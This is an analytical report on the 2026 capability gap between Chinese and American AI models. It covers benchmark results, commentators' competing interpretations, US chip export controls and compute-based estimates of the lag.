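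Training for the public tests can't fully explain the wider gap. The new index includes FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test of 132 tasks from real software projects. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 scored 28 per cent on it, above the 25.7 per cent scored by Gemini 4 Argon, an American model that is far ahead on the overall index (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*). The Chinese models did worst in science, where the new tests are particularly hard, so difficulty probably accounts for much of the gap.

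Cloutier and colleagues had argued in August that it is a mistake to judge every generation of models by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. A newer set gives a better idea of the gap at the frontier today, but the new score cannot be compared with January's.

### November and December 2026

The next change occurred while the tests stayed the same. OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models on 17 November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon a day later, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then took first place. The table gives some of the scores Huxiu reported for version 5 of the Intelligence Index as of 8 December.

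| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 54 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | 51 |
| MiniMax M4 | MiniMax | 47 |
| GLM-5.4 | Zhipu | 42 |

In about six weeks, the highest American score rose by 7 points and the highest Chinese score by 1, so the gap grew from 12 points to 18. American companies held all the top ten places. M4 was 12th, Kimi K3.1 Pro 13th and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max 15th. Even the second-tier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored higher than every Chinese flagship.

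Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax also released new flagships in those weeks, so the timing of American releases alone doesn't explain the wider gap. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 10 points higher than its predecessor. It has 750 billion parameters, and Zhipu says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The index only partly supports that claim, since GLM-5.4 scored 5 points below M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters. The new Chinese models mostly caught up with Kimi K3.1 Pro or came closer to it, while the best American models moved further ahead.

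Chinese models had also lost some of their price advantage. Running GLM-5.4 on one of the index's tasks cost an average of $5.08, while GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 15 points more. In September Mozilla could still describe the best open model as nearly as good as the leader and much cheaper. The comparison depends on how long a model works on each task. Artificial Analysis found in October that Claude Opus 5.5, the leader that month, scored 58 at its highest effort setting, for $10.04 a task, and 35 at its lowest, for $0.98. A customer spending only a dollar a task would therefore have got much less from it than its ranking suggested.

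Other tests of the new American models give less detail about China. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models also lead the ECI. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that Astra came first overall on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design and law, but did badly in software engineering.

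In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. News from Zhipu and Moonshot fits this warning. Zhipu has missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and Moonshot expects that the usual six months between its major releases could become 12 or more if it loses access to computing power abroad, according to people who spoke to The Business Times. Longer waits between releases could add months to Epoch's measure of the gap.

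### Coding, science, mathematics and security

The gap varies widely across the fields that the overall scores combine. The table uses results reported by Artificial Analysis to compare the best result in October with the best from an open-weight model on five of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index. All of these open-weight models are Chinese. The last column gives the leader's odds of success divided by the open model's.

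| Field | Test | Best model | Best open-weight model | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% | 1 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, 28% | 2.2 |
| Physics | CritPt v2, hard questions | GPT-6 Astra, 72% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 45% | 3.1 |
| Scientific research | Terminal-Bench-Science | GPT-6 Astra, 63% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 34% | 3.3 |
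| Knowledge and reasoning | HLE-Diamond | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 37% | 3.6 |

The gap is smallest in coding, where Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model on one of the two tests. In Terminal-Bench, the model works through a command line, the text interface programmers use to control a computer. FrontierCode has a stricter standard. It tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's change, and a change that fails any essential check gets no points. Chinese models seem to be closer to the frontier in completing programming tasks than in writing code that maintainers would want to keep.

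The gap in science is large, but its size varies among the Chinese models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, K3.1 Pro scored 34 per cent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 scored 13, and most of the other open models scored under 10. Claude Haiku 5.5, the small American model, scored 20. One Chinese model is within reach of the leaders on this test, but that doesn't mean Chinese developers in general are.

In mathematics, the size of the gap depends on how hard the problems are. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on CAISI's competition problems for high school students, but Kimi K3 was far behind on the harder FrontierMath. The American models have also been improving quickly at mathematics. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics, although Claude Fable 5.1 remained ahead of it in software engineering.

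In October, the best open model in cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, which scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, compared with 171 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Mantell and Stewart estimate that open models were six to seven months behind, because GLM-5.3 scored between GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. They advise caution because some scores are based on only a few tests. GLM-5.3 had been out since August, so measuring from its release would shorten the gap by about two months. In the UK's December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on two simulated networks, which suggests that Chinese models have since improved.

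Epoch's staff also gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. No model reliably met their standards. The best closed models did well on clearly defined coding and data analysis tasks, but the open ones struggled even with those. With so few tasks, this is weak evidence about the size of the gap, but it suggests that good coding scores may not carry over to other office work.

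### Which changes are real

Several of the figures share the same data, so treating them as separate findings would count the same tests several times. Mozilla's 3 points in September, NeuronFeed's 4 points and Huxiu's 18 all come from the Intelligence Index, and scaling01's July estimates used that index and the ECI. Mozilla's 4.4 months is a new calculation from METR's data, so its agreement with Epoch's four months is stronger evidence, although the two cover different periods.

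| Date | Source | Measure | Who trails | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI | Chinese models | 7 months on average |
| January 2026 | Huxiu | Intelligence Index, version 4 | Chinese models | 4 points |
| March 2026 | Stanford HAI | Arena votes | Chinese models | 2.7% |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI | Open models | 4 months, 8 points |
| May 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | LiveBench, apparently | Chinese models | 9% |
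| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | LiveBench, apparently | Chinese models | 6% |
| July 2026 | Mozilla | Overall performance | Open models | 3% |
| After Kimi K3's release | NeuronFeed | Intelligence Index, version 4 | Open models | 4 points |
| September 2026 | Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | Intelligence Index, version 4 | Open models | 3 points |
| September 2026 | Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | METR's task lengths | Open models | 4.4 months |
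| October 2026 | China Daily | Overall performance | Chinese models | About 3% |
| October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | ECI for cybersecurity | Open models | 6 to 7 months |
| 27 October 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Intelligence Index, version 5 | Open models | 12 points |
| 8 December 2026 | Huxiu | Intelligence Index, version 5 | Chinese models | 18 points |

The percentages in particular can't be read as a trend. Stanford's 2.7 per cent is from March, when Bloomberg Intelligence's average was still 10 to 15 per cent. Both organisations were looking at much the same models, so the difference comes from the measure. December's 18-point gap is 28 per cent of Fable 5.2's score, but the gap did not grow ninefold after China Daily's report in October.

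The jump from 3 points to 12 in October also came from a change in Artificial Analysis's tests, not in the models. Huxiu compared 4 points in January with 18 in December, which combines the effect of the new tests with a real increase. On the various releases of version 4, the gap was 4 points in January, 4 after Kimi K3 came out, and 3 in September and October. It may have been wider between those readings.

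Changes on a single scale are better evidence. On the ECI, the best Chinese model was about 8 points behind in both December 2025 and late April 2026, and about 5 behind when Kimi K3 came out in July. The gap therefore probably did narrow in early summer, and the fall in Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate from 9 to 6 per cent supports this. It may have narrowed less than it seems, because K3's score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

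The gap has widened since then, and the evidence for this is stronger. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, it grew by half in six weeks. The tests were mostly private and did not change during that time, and developers in both countries were releasing new flagship models. The gap on the ECI also widened after GPT-6 Astra came out. On present evidence, the American lead in overall ability is at least as large as it was at the end of 2025, though a Chinese model has been level or ahead in some kinds of coding.

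## How Chinese and American commentators read the gap

Commentators in both countries have relied on much the same public rankings, but their conclusions have not divided neatly by nationality. In 2026 the founder of a leading Chinese developer warned that China might be falling further behind, while an analyst at an American think tank said it had caught up. Many commentators stood to gain from persuading others that the gap was large or small, through benefits such as sales, funding or a change in export rules.

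### Is the gap closing?

In January 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, told a Beijing audience that the gap between Chinese and American models "might still be widening", in ChinaTalk's translation. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* quotes him as saying only that it may not have narrowed. He was disagreeing with people who thought China's successful open models had surpassed America's. He said that most American models were still closed and that Chinese developers were "playing in open source to make ourselves feel good".

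Keeping a model closed does not improve it, so Tang probably meant that China was leading in open models, where the best American developers were not competing. He gave no figures, but according to Epoch AI's later estimates, the gap did widen during 2025.

Tang's warning is more credible because Zhipu had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, and its new investors would presumably have preferred better news. But he did have one reason to stress the difficulties, since he said later that day that the government might be able to help give researchers more time for innovation.

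The same month, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told a CNBC podcast that Chinese models were perhaps "only a matter of months behind" Western ones, according to Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models*. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported this as a prediction that the gap would close within months. But Hassabis's quoted words describe how far behind Chinese models were at the time, and a lag of a few months can persist for years.

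Hassabis cited models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, so he and Tang were partly judging the same work. They could both have been right, since a gap of a few months can still be growing. Hassabis also pointed out that Chinese laboratories had not yet produced scientific breakthroughs, and blamed their mindset more than their talent or hardware. This comparison favors DeepMind, which is known for its research.

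By early summer many Americans thought their country's lead was growing. Aqib Zakaria, a staff writer at ChinaTalk, said in its podcast *Kimi and Xi* that GLM-5.2 and then Kimi K3 had shattered "that illusion". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for another six months, according to Fortune (2026), and Elon Musk had suggested early 2027. On 17 July, the day after K3's release, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The article was more cautious than its title and said that a cushion of six to 12 months "may have collapsed".

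Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, wrote in his report on K3 that China's lag, conventionally put at six to eight months, had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. His estimate matches the Artificial Analysis index but not the Epoch Capabilities Index, where K3 was more than four months behind. The report's title, "China has caught up in frontier AI", overstates his own estimate, which still puts China weeks behind.

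Fedasiuk was less certain when he spoke to the South China Morning Post that week: "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on" (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). The article says the lead had "seemingly" shrunk from months to weeks, and cites new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. It discloses that Alibaba owns the newspaper.

Fedasiuk, who specialises in competition with China, told The Washington Post that the question was which country would provide "the digital lifeblood of the global economy". According to UDLAP, a Mexican university, he expects the rivalry to shift towards infrastructure and thinks export controls have slowed the expansion of Chinese AI without stopping its development. As someone who wants Washington to compete harder, he has reason to emphasise how close China is, but his published doubts suggest he was not simply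 making a case.

American officials disagreed about K3. On 17 July David Sacks, an AI investor who advised the White House on technology, called its success "concerning" and warned that the United States could lose the race. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) connects the warning to his campaign for light regulation. Six days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote on X that K3 was still behind the leading American models. Each man chose an accurate result that suited his purpose. Sacks had pointed to a ranking for web-page code, in which K3 came first, and Lutnick pointed to CAISI's hacking tests, in which it trailed badly.

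Lutnick went further in September, arguing that China could not take the lead. He compared American developers to a teacher and Chinese developers to a student, who "can't be in the lead" because Chinese models learn from American ones (Axios, *Lutnick's G20 summit flex*, 2026). This would be a good argument if Chinese developers only trained their models to imitate American answers, since an imitator rarely beats the original.

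But Chinese developers also use other methods. Tang told the Beijing audience that users had asked GLM-4.5 to write a version of the game Plants vs. Zombies, and the result was full of bugs. Zhipu then collected many programming environments in which a computer could check the model's work, and trained the model on the feedback. A model can learn from such checks without a teacher model, so the method does not limit it to a level below that of American models.

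Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, also said that distillation could not explain K3's performance. His view deserves some weight because OpenAI has long blamed distillation for rapid Chinese progress. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations puts more emphasis on distillation and notes that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. This suggests K3's training data included text from Claude, but it doesn't show how much of K3's ability came from that text.

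Lutnick's job gives him a reason to play down Chinese models. He oversees CAISI and considers the worldwide success of American technology an important part of his portfolio. In a 2025 NIST press release, he called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." He made the teacher comparison the day before he was due to interview the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI at a G20 meeting.

Other estimates from Washington were in between. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August that Chinese models were potentially only three to six months behind. Khanna (2026) urged CAISI to keep studying how those models manipulate content, a request that is more pressing if the models are good. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute gave about seven months as the generally accepted figure, according to the American Enterprise Institute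 (AEI). He was describing how Chinese companies had taken American advances. Neither estimate was far from Epoch's historical average.

### The odds at AGI-Next

Tang gave his warning at AGI-Next, a summit that Zhipu and Tsinghua University held on 10 January. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, also gave talks. DeepSeek sent nobody. Tang and Lin later joined a panel with Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Yao Shunyu, who had recently left OpenAI for Tencent. The moderator, Li Guangmi, finished by asking how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years.

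| Speaker | Probability | Main reason | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | "Quite high" | Chinese teams quickly reproduce what others have discovered | Chip-making machines, business customers who pay, more risk-taking |
| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | 20% | The US may have 10 to 100 times as much compute | Designing models and chips together, more risk-taking |
| Yang Qiang, HKUST | No figure, but hopeful | China caught up on the internet, which also began in the US | Better AI products for businesses |
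| Tang Jie, Zhipu | No figure | A gap in research remains, but younger researchers are bolder | A better environment for research, and persistence |

Lin first called the question dangerous, because speakers at such events aren't supposed to be discouraging. He gave his estimate of 20 per cent only after the moderator pressed him, and added that it was "already very optimistic". His pessimism is more convincing because he worked for a company that sells AI.

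Part of his argument was that OpenAI and other American developers spend a huge amount of compute on research for the next generation of models, while his own side used most of its supply just to meet existing commitments. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who later visited Moonshot, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in Interconnects. He thought Chinese laboratories could devote a larger share of their smaller supply to training because AI use had taken off later in China. Both may be right about the companies they knew, because Alibaba, unlike Moonshot, has a large cloud business to serve.

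Lin's hope for chips came from a missed opportunity. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked him whether AI models would still be Transformers, the design behind nearly all language models, in three years, which is how long a new chip would take to bring out. He answered that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. In 2026 he was still there, the models were still Transformers, and he regretted not pushing the chip team harder. The two teams had not understood each other's work, and this held back Chinese hardware, as did American export controls.

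Yao was more optimistic, mainly because Chinese companies had caught up and often done better in manufacturing and electric cars. Zhou Hongyi had used the same comparison. But earlier in the discussion, Yao had named OpenAI when the moderator asked which company was most likely to lead if a new paradigm, or basic method of improving models, appeared in 2027. He said Chinese researchers preferred problems already shown to be solvable, such as pretraining, to open ones, such as giving a model long-term memory.

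The two answers are hard to reconcile. A company that quickly copies each new method can get very close to the leader, but will pass it only if new methods stop coming or it carries them out better. Yao acknowledged this, saying that leading a new paradigm might be the core problem China still had to solve. His answer of "quite high" therefore seems to depend on a change in research habits that he hoped for but could not show was happening.

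Yao also explained why a gap that most people don't notice could still matter. He thought most consumers, especially in China, used AI as a better search engine and didn't need the strongest model, but business customers did. In his example, a strong model completes eight or nine of an employee's ten daily tasks, and a weaker one completes five or six. Because the employee doesn't know which tasks the weaker model got wrong, checking its work takes extra effort. Yao said this was why many Americans would pay $200 a month for the best model when the next one cost $50 or $20. The numbers are invented, but the argument is a good reply to Alvin Graylin's view that a small difference in quality isn't worth a large difference in price.

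Yang Qiang's answer was closest to the argument for applications. He said that the internet began in the United States, but that China caught up quickly and produced world-leading applications such as WeChat. He was more confident about consumer products than about business software, where Chinese customers are less willing to pay. His example supports the claim that China can lead in applications, but it does little to answer the moderator's question, because WeChat's success did not depend on the most advanced underlying technology.

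Tang thought the cost of progress might give Chinese developers an opening. He proposed measuring "intelligence efficiency", the gain in ability for each unit of investment. If a developer increases its training data from 30 to 100 terabytes, spends one or two billion and gets little in return, more money and chips are less of an advantage. He was sure a more efficient paradigm would appear in 2026 and hoped Zhipu would find it, though he admitted the company might not. The autumn's rankings showed little sign of such a reversal.

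Nobody can check these odds against the outcome before 2029, and Li did not define what would make a company the leader. Going by Arena's web-page ranking, Moonshot could have called itself the leader six months later.

### What each side is racing for

A lead of a few months matters a great deal if the first country to build a certain kind of AI gains a lasting advantage, but much less if the benefits come slowly, as companies learn to use the technology.

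Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers' goal is a general-purpose technology that improves manufacturing, health care, education and other services, not artificial general intelligence (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). He based this on national plans going back to 2017, including the AI Plus programme. In his account, China is running several races at once, for cheaper models, wider use and AI in physical machines such as robots.

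Chan agreed that the best Chinese models were behind by "several months or more". He also thought the United States would have a decisive advantage if everything depended on compute and a race to AGI. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend more than $53 billion over three years.

Official plans are good evidence of what Beijing funds, but weaker evidence of what it would do with more chips and capital. Chan himself attributed China's priorities partly to its shortage of both, so they might change if the shortage ended. He also noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI. The distinction is therefore mostly between the Chinese government and some developers, not between the two countries.

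Chan's policy advice follows from his view of the race. He supported export controls but called them partial solutions, and wanted most of the government's effort to go into strengthening American AI. He said distillation was serious but did not fully explain Chinese progress, which may have been less emphasis than committee members expected at a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

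The hosts of the ChinaTalk podcast also think Beijing sees AI as a normal technology that should be cheap and widely available. They were discussing Xi Jinping's July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in which he endorsed open-source AI and demanded that AI always remain under human control. On this view, China can safely refuse American chips for a while and wait for its own. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, warned that the government's view could prove "spectacularly wrong" within months, and that it would probably change course if a model frightened it.

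Anthropic has made the most detailed American case for keeping a large lead. Its policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, predicts that "transformative" AI, comparable to a country of geniuses in a data centre, will arrive by 2028. *2028* argues that the developer with the most compute can train the best models and run the most experiments, and that those models then help build their successors, so an early advantage grows. It also argues that a government can put a new military or hacking ability into use within weeks, before its rivals have anything similar.

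Anthropic's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws on its own. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get into critical American infrastructure. The company also worries that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly.

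In May, Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more, and it wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the worse scenario in its paper, Chinese models are still slightly behind in 2028, but Beijing gains more from AI because it puts it to use faster. Anthropic therefore concedes part of the argument for applications, even though it ranks model ability as the most important part of the competition.

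Anthropic asks the US government for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for exports of American AI. All three would help it commercially, which is a reason to look closely at the assumptions behind its argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, did so in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He challenged seven of them:

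1. Transformative AI will arrive in about two years, so only actions taken now will count.
2. Its abilities will spread through economies and armed forces almost immediately.
3. If Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones, China will do better at using them.
4. The only alternatives are an American lead and the spread of authoritarian AI.
5. If a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos, the party would have had it first.
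6. Chinese laboratories depend on distilling American models.
7. A close race discourages responsible development.

Ding saw "some validity" in the fifth of the seven, because Chinese rules may require companies to report software flaws to the government, though it is unclear whom the rules cover. He was unconvinced by the seventh but called it an important question for research.

Ding's main objection is about timing. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper puts it in 2028. Ding joked that the technology is always two years away. The date has slipped much as the Chinese "year zero" forecasts did, although one postponement is weak evidence that the event won't happen.

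If AI changes the balance of power by 2028, slowing China for two years could help the United States a lot, even if the controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry. If the change takes more than ten years, China has time to build that industry, and the United States may have gained little and lost a source of influence.

Ding has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity, for instance, took decades to transform armed forces. He concedes that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development. But he cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. They had to reorganise their work around the AI, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up its output. Ding thinks an entire economy or army would need much longer to adjust.

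A reader commented below the article that Ding had not taken seriously the possibility of massive improvement in a short time. The criticism is fair because the technologies in his historical examples could not help people adopt them, while a capable AI agent might. Ding's reputation is also at stake because he wrote a book on how slowly such technologies spread.

How quickly a new model brings change may depend on its use. An attacker can start hacking with one as soon as there are computers to run it on, without reorganising a factory or an army. Within a week of Kimi K3's release, British and American testers had watched it complete a simulated network attack. Anthropic's fear of rapid change is therefore more plausible for hacking than for the economy as a whole, though Ding doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

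Other American critics dispute that there will be a single winner. Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, said that the country with the best models and infrastructure would probably win "the 21st century", according to AEI. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues instead that models are becoming a commodity. It cites data from Cursor showing that the most popular model changed almost every month in 2025. But the lead can keep passing between companies and still stay within one country, as it has on the ECI. The essay's better example is video generation, where it puts models from the Chinese companies Kuaishou and ByteDance well ahead of OpenAI's and Google's.

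### Chinese scholars and state media

Guancha.cn, a Chinese news site, had described the American mood as close to panic. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, was calmer when the site interviewed her in August 2026. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), she says that Kimi K3 shows the gap narrowing and that chip controls have not kept Chinese models away from the frontier. She also points out that Moonshot acknowledges in its technical report that K3 is less capable overall than the best closed American models.

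That admission is useful evidence, because a developer has an incentive to present its model as the best. Her conclusion about chip controls is weaker, because although Chinese models came close to the frontier despite the controls, they might have come closer, or done so sooner, without them.

Cai was also sceptical that American pressure makes Chinese AI stronger. She said it can force companies to innovate, but could "entrench the technology gap" if they duplicate each other's work or settle for poor substitutes. She listed advanced chips, specialised talent and inconsistent data among China's weaknesses. She considered it too binary to say that Americans build frontier models while the Chinese build applications, and added that having many applications does not mean they are good.

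The interviewer asked about Gary Marcus, an American critic of the AI industry who had written that China had very nearly caught up and that the United States could not win the race. Cai, a Chinese scholar, replied that Marcus represented neither American industry nor the American government. She agreed with him that a temporary lead in models would not settle the competition, but she was more cautious than he was and thought chips, computing power and military uses would remain scarce and strategically important.

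Cai has interests of her own. She is deputy director of a Fudan centre on AI governance, and Beijing would like Washington to believe her warning that a ban on Chinese models would backfire. But she also described specific American interests. Nvidia wants to keep selling chips to China, she said, while Anthropic supports strict controls and Meta prefers open models. Start-ups fear safety rules that only large companies can afford.

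Six days later, two researchers at Renmin University's Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies made a stronger claim. The headline of their Chinese article, *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑* (Shen and Dong, 2026), says that the gap is only 2.7 per cent and that the two countries are running side by side. The English version, in China Daily, refers more mildly to "a phase of parallel technological progress".

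The figure is Stanford's from March. It was a poor measure of ability, and by August it was also out of date. Kimi K3 would have been better evidence, since it had tied with an American model on Arena's text ranking a month earlier. The other comparison, of 26 major computing clusters in the United States with 22 in China, does not account for their size.

Shen and Dong acknowledged that the United States still had an edge in top models and elite researchers. They wrote to call for cooperation on safety, climate change and aid to developing countries. Parity suits that argument, because a country level with the United States has a better claim to an equal say in the rules. China Daily is a state newspaper, and national prestige is also at stake.

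In June another state newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, published *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), which attacked the motives behind Anthropic's paper and hardly discussed the size of the gap. The staff reporters argued that Anthropic wanted to make its rivals look dependent on American technology, use political power against them and sell more abroad. They noted that generating 50 million tokens with Anthropic's models reportedly cost dozens of times more than with DeepSeek's, and that the company had advertised for a geopolitical analyst at up to $295,000 a year.

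These facts show that Anthropic has a commercial interest, but the reporters explicitly set aside the merits of its proposals. They offered no evidence that Chinese developers could do without American chips or had not distilled American models.

Anthropic had dismissed Chinese claims that export controls were futile. It wrote that the claims came mainly from officials and state media, who probably wanted to influence American policy, while executives at Chinese laboratories complained about shortages. The AGI-Next discussion largely supports Anthropic on the shortages. Lin described his side as "poor people" in computing power, and Yao named chip production as a main bottleneck. But both also thought that scarcity had made, or could make, Chinese teams more efficient.

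Some Chinese press coverage has also been doubtful. In December the business site Huxiu asked in a headline whether the gap had widened again, a possibility Tang had raised 11 months earlier.

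## What narrows and widens the gap

Chinese developers have fewer and slower chips than their American rivals, and a new American rule could leave them with even fewer. They have made up part of the difference by adopting methods that others had already shown to work and by training on American models' answers. The gap also looks smaller when an American company finishes a model but doesn't release it.

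### Export controls

American controls first targeted individual companies such as Huawei. Cai Cuihong told Guancha.cn that the Biden administration then extended the controls to the whole process of building frontier AI. In 2022 it restricted advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly.

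The United States loosened its policy in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, had by default refused licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. It now judges each application separately, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that an exporter must show that the total computing power it sends will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers.

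Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them abroad. In May, BIS confirmed that its licence rules cover the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). A Chinese developer therefore could not freely buy the best Nvidia chips for a branch in Malaysia, but it could rent them from someone else's data centre there. Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3, according to a report by The Information cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

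A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close this route. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s, according to KIberblick.

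A rough calculation shows what a developer could do with 750 H100s. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. A model with 66 billion active parameters, like MiniMax's M4, would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train on 30 trillion tokens (an assumed figure). An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40 per cent of that in practice. The training run would take:

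1.2 × 10^25 / (750 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 4 × 10^7 seconds, or about 15 months

The threshold therefore allows fine-tuning and serving some customers, but it is too low for training a flagship model in a reasonable time. Renting from several data centres would not get around this, because the limit applies to the combined total of sites linked to work as one.

The rule came too late to explain why the gap widened in the autumn. Developers had already trained the models they released then, and data centres over the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule's effects should appear in the next generation of models. Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains on rented chips abroad, and it is now looking for capacity in Europe, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). If Moonshot lost all its foreign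 computing power, Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027.

The effect on the measured gap depends on how often better Chinese models come out, because under Epoch AI's counting method the gap grows by a day every day until the next one. If Moonshot were the only Chinese developer at the frontier, releasing a model every 12 months instead of every six would raise the average gap by three months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release as the last. Other Chinese developers will release models in between, so the real effect should be smaller, unless the rule slows them too.

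### How much of the gap compute could explain

At the AGI-Next summit, Lin Junyang estimated that American compute might exceed China's by ten to a hundred times. This was one engineer's impression, but the investment plans that Kyle Chan described to Congress make it plausible.

The gap in research compute may be even larger, since serving customers used most of the compute on Lin's side. Suppose an American developer has ten times as much compute as a Chinese one and uses half of it for research, while the Chinese developer can spare only a tenth. The American developer then has 50 times as much compute for research.

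This affects which ideas a laboratory can test. Lin told the summit that his team could not run every experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, so it used one with 1.8 billion, according to ChinaTalk. Training the smaller model on the same data takes about a quarter of the compute. But a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and a team with little compute finds this out late or not at all.

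One way to turn a shortage of compute into time is to ask how fast developers learn to do more with less. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer could get the same result a year later with a sixth of the compute. If two developers use equally good methods but one has r times less compute for its training run, the lag in months is:

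12 × ln(r) / ln(g)

Here g is the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year through better methods and larger training runs. The table gives the lag for g = 6, where training runs stay the same size, and for g = 24, where they also grow fourfold a year. The fourfold figure is only an illustration.

| Leader's advantage in training compute | Lag if only methods improve | Lag if training runs also grow fourfold a year |
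|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 3 months |
| 4 times | 9 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 15 months | 9 months |
| 100 times | 31 months | 17 months |

Most estimates for 2026 put the gap at four to eight months. A two- to fourfold disadvantage in training compute would be enough to explain that, while a hundredfold disadvantage would imply a much wider gap than anyone has measured recently. However, Lin was comparing the two countries' total supplies, and a developer can concentrate its compute on one important run. The largest training runs therefore probably differ much less in compute than the total supplies do.

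Compute could more than explain the whole gap. If Lin was even roughly right, it is more surprising that Chinese models are so close than that they are behind.

### Huawei's chips in late 2026

China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei's Ascend series. Meituan and MiniMax have trained large models wholly or partly on Chinese chips. DeepSeek has used Huawei chips to run its models and reportedly plans to train V5 mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). Zhipu has switched on part of a data centre that uses only Chinese chips.

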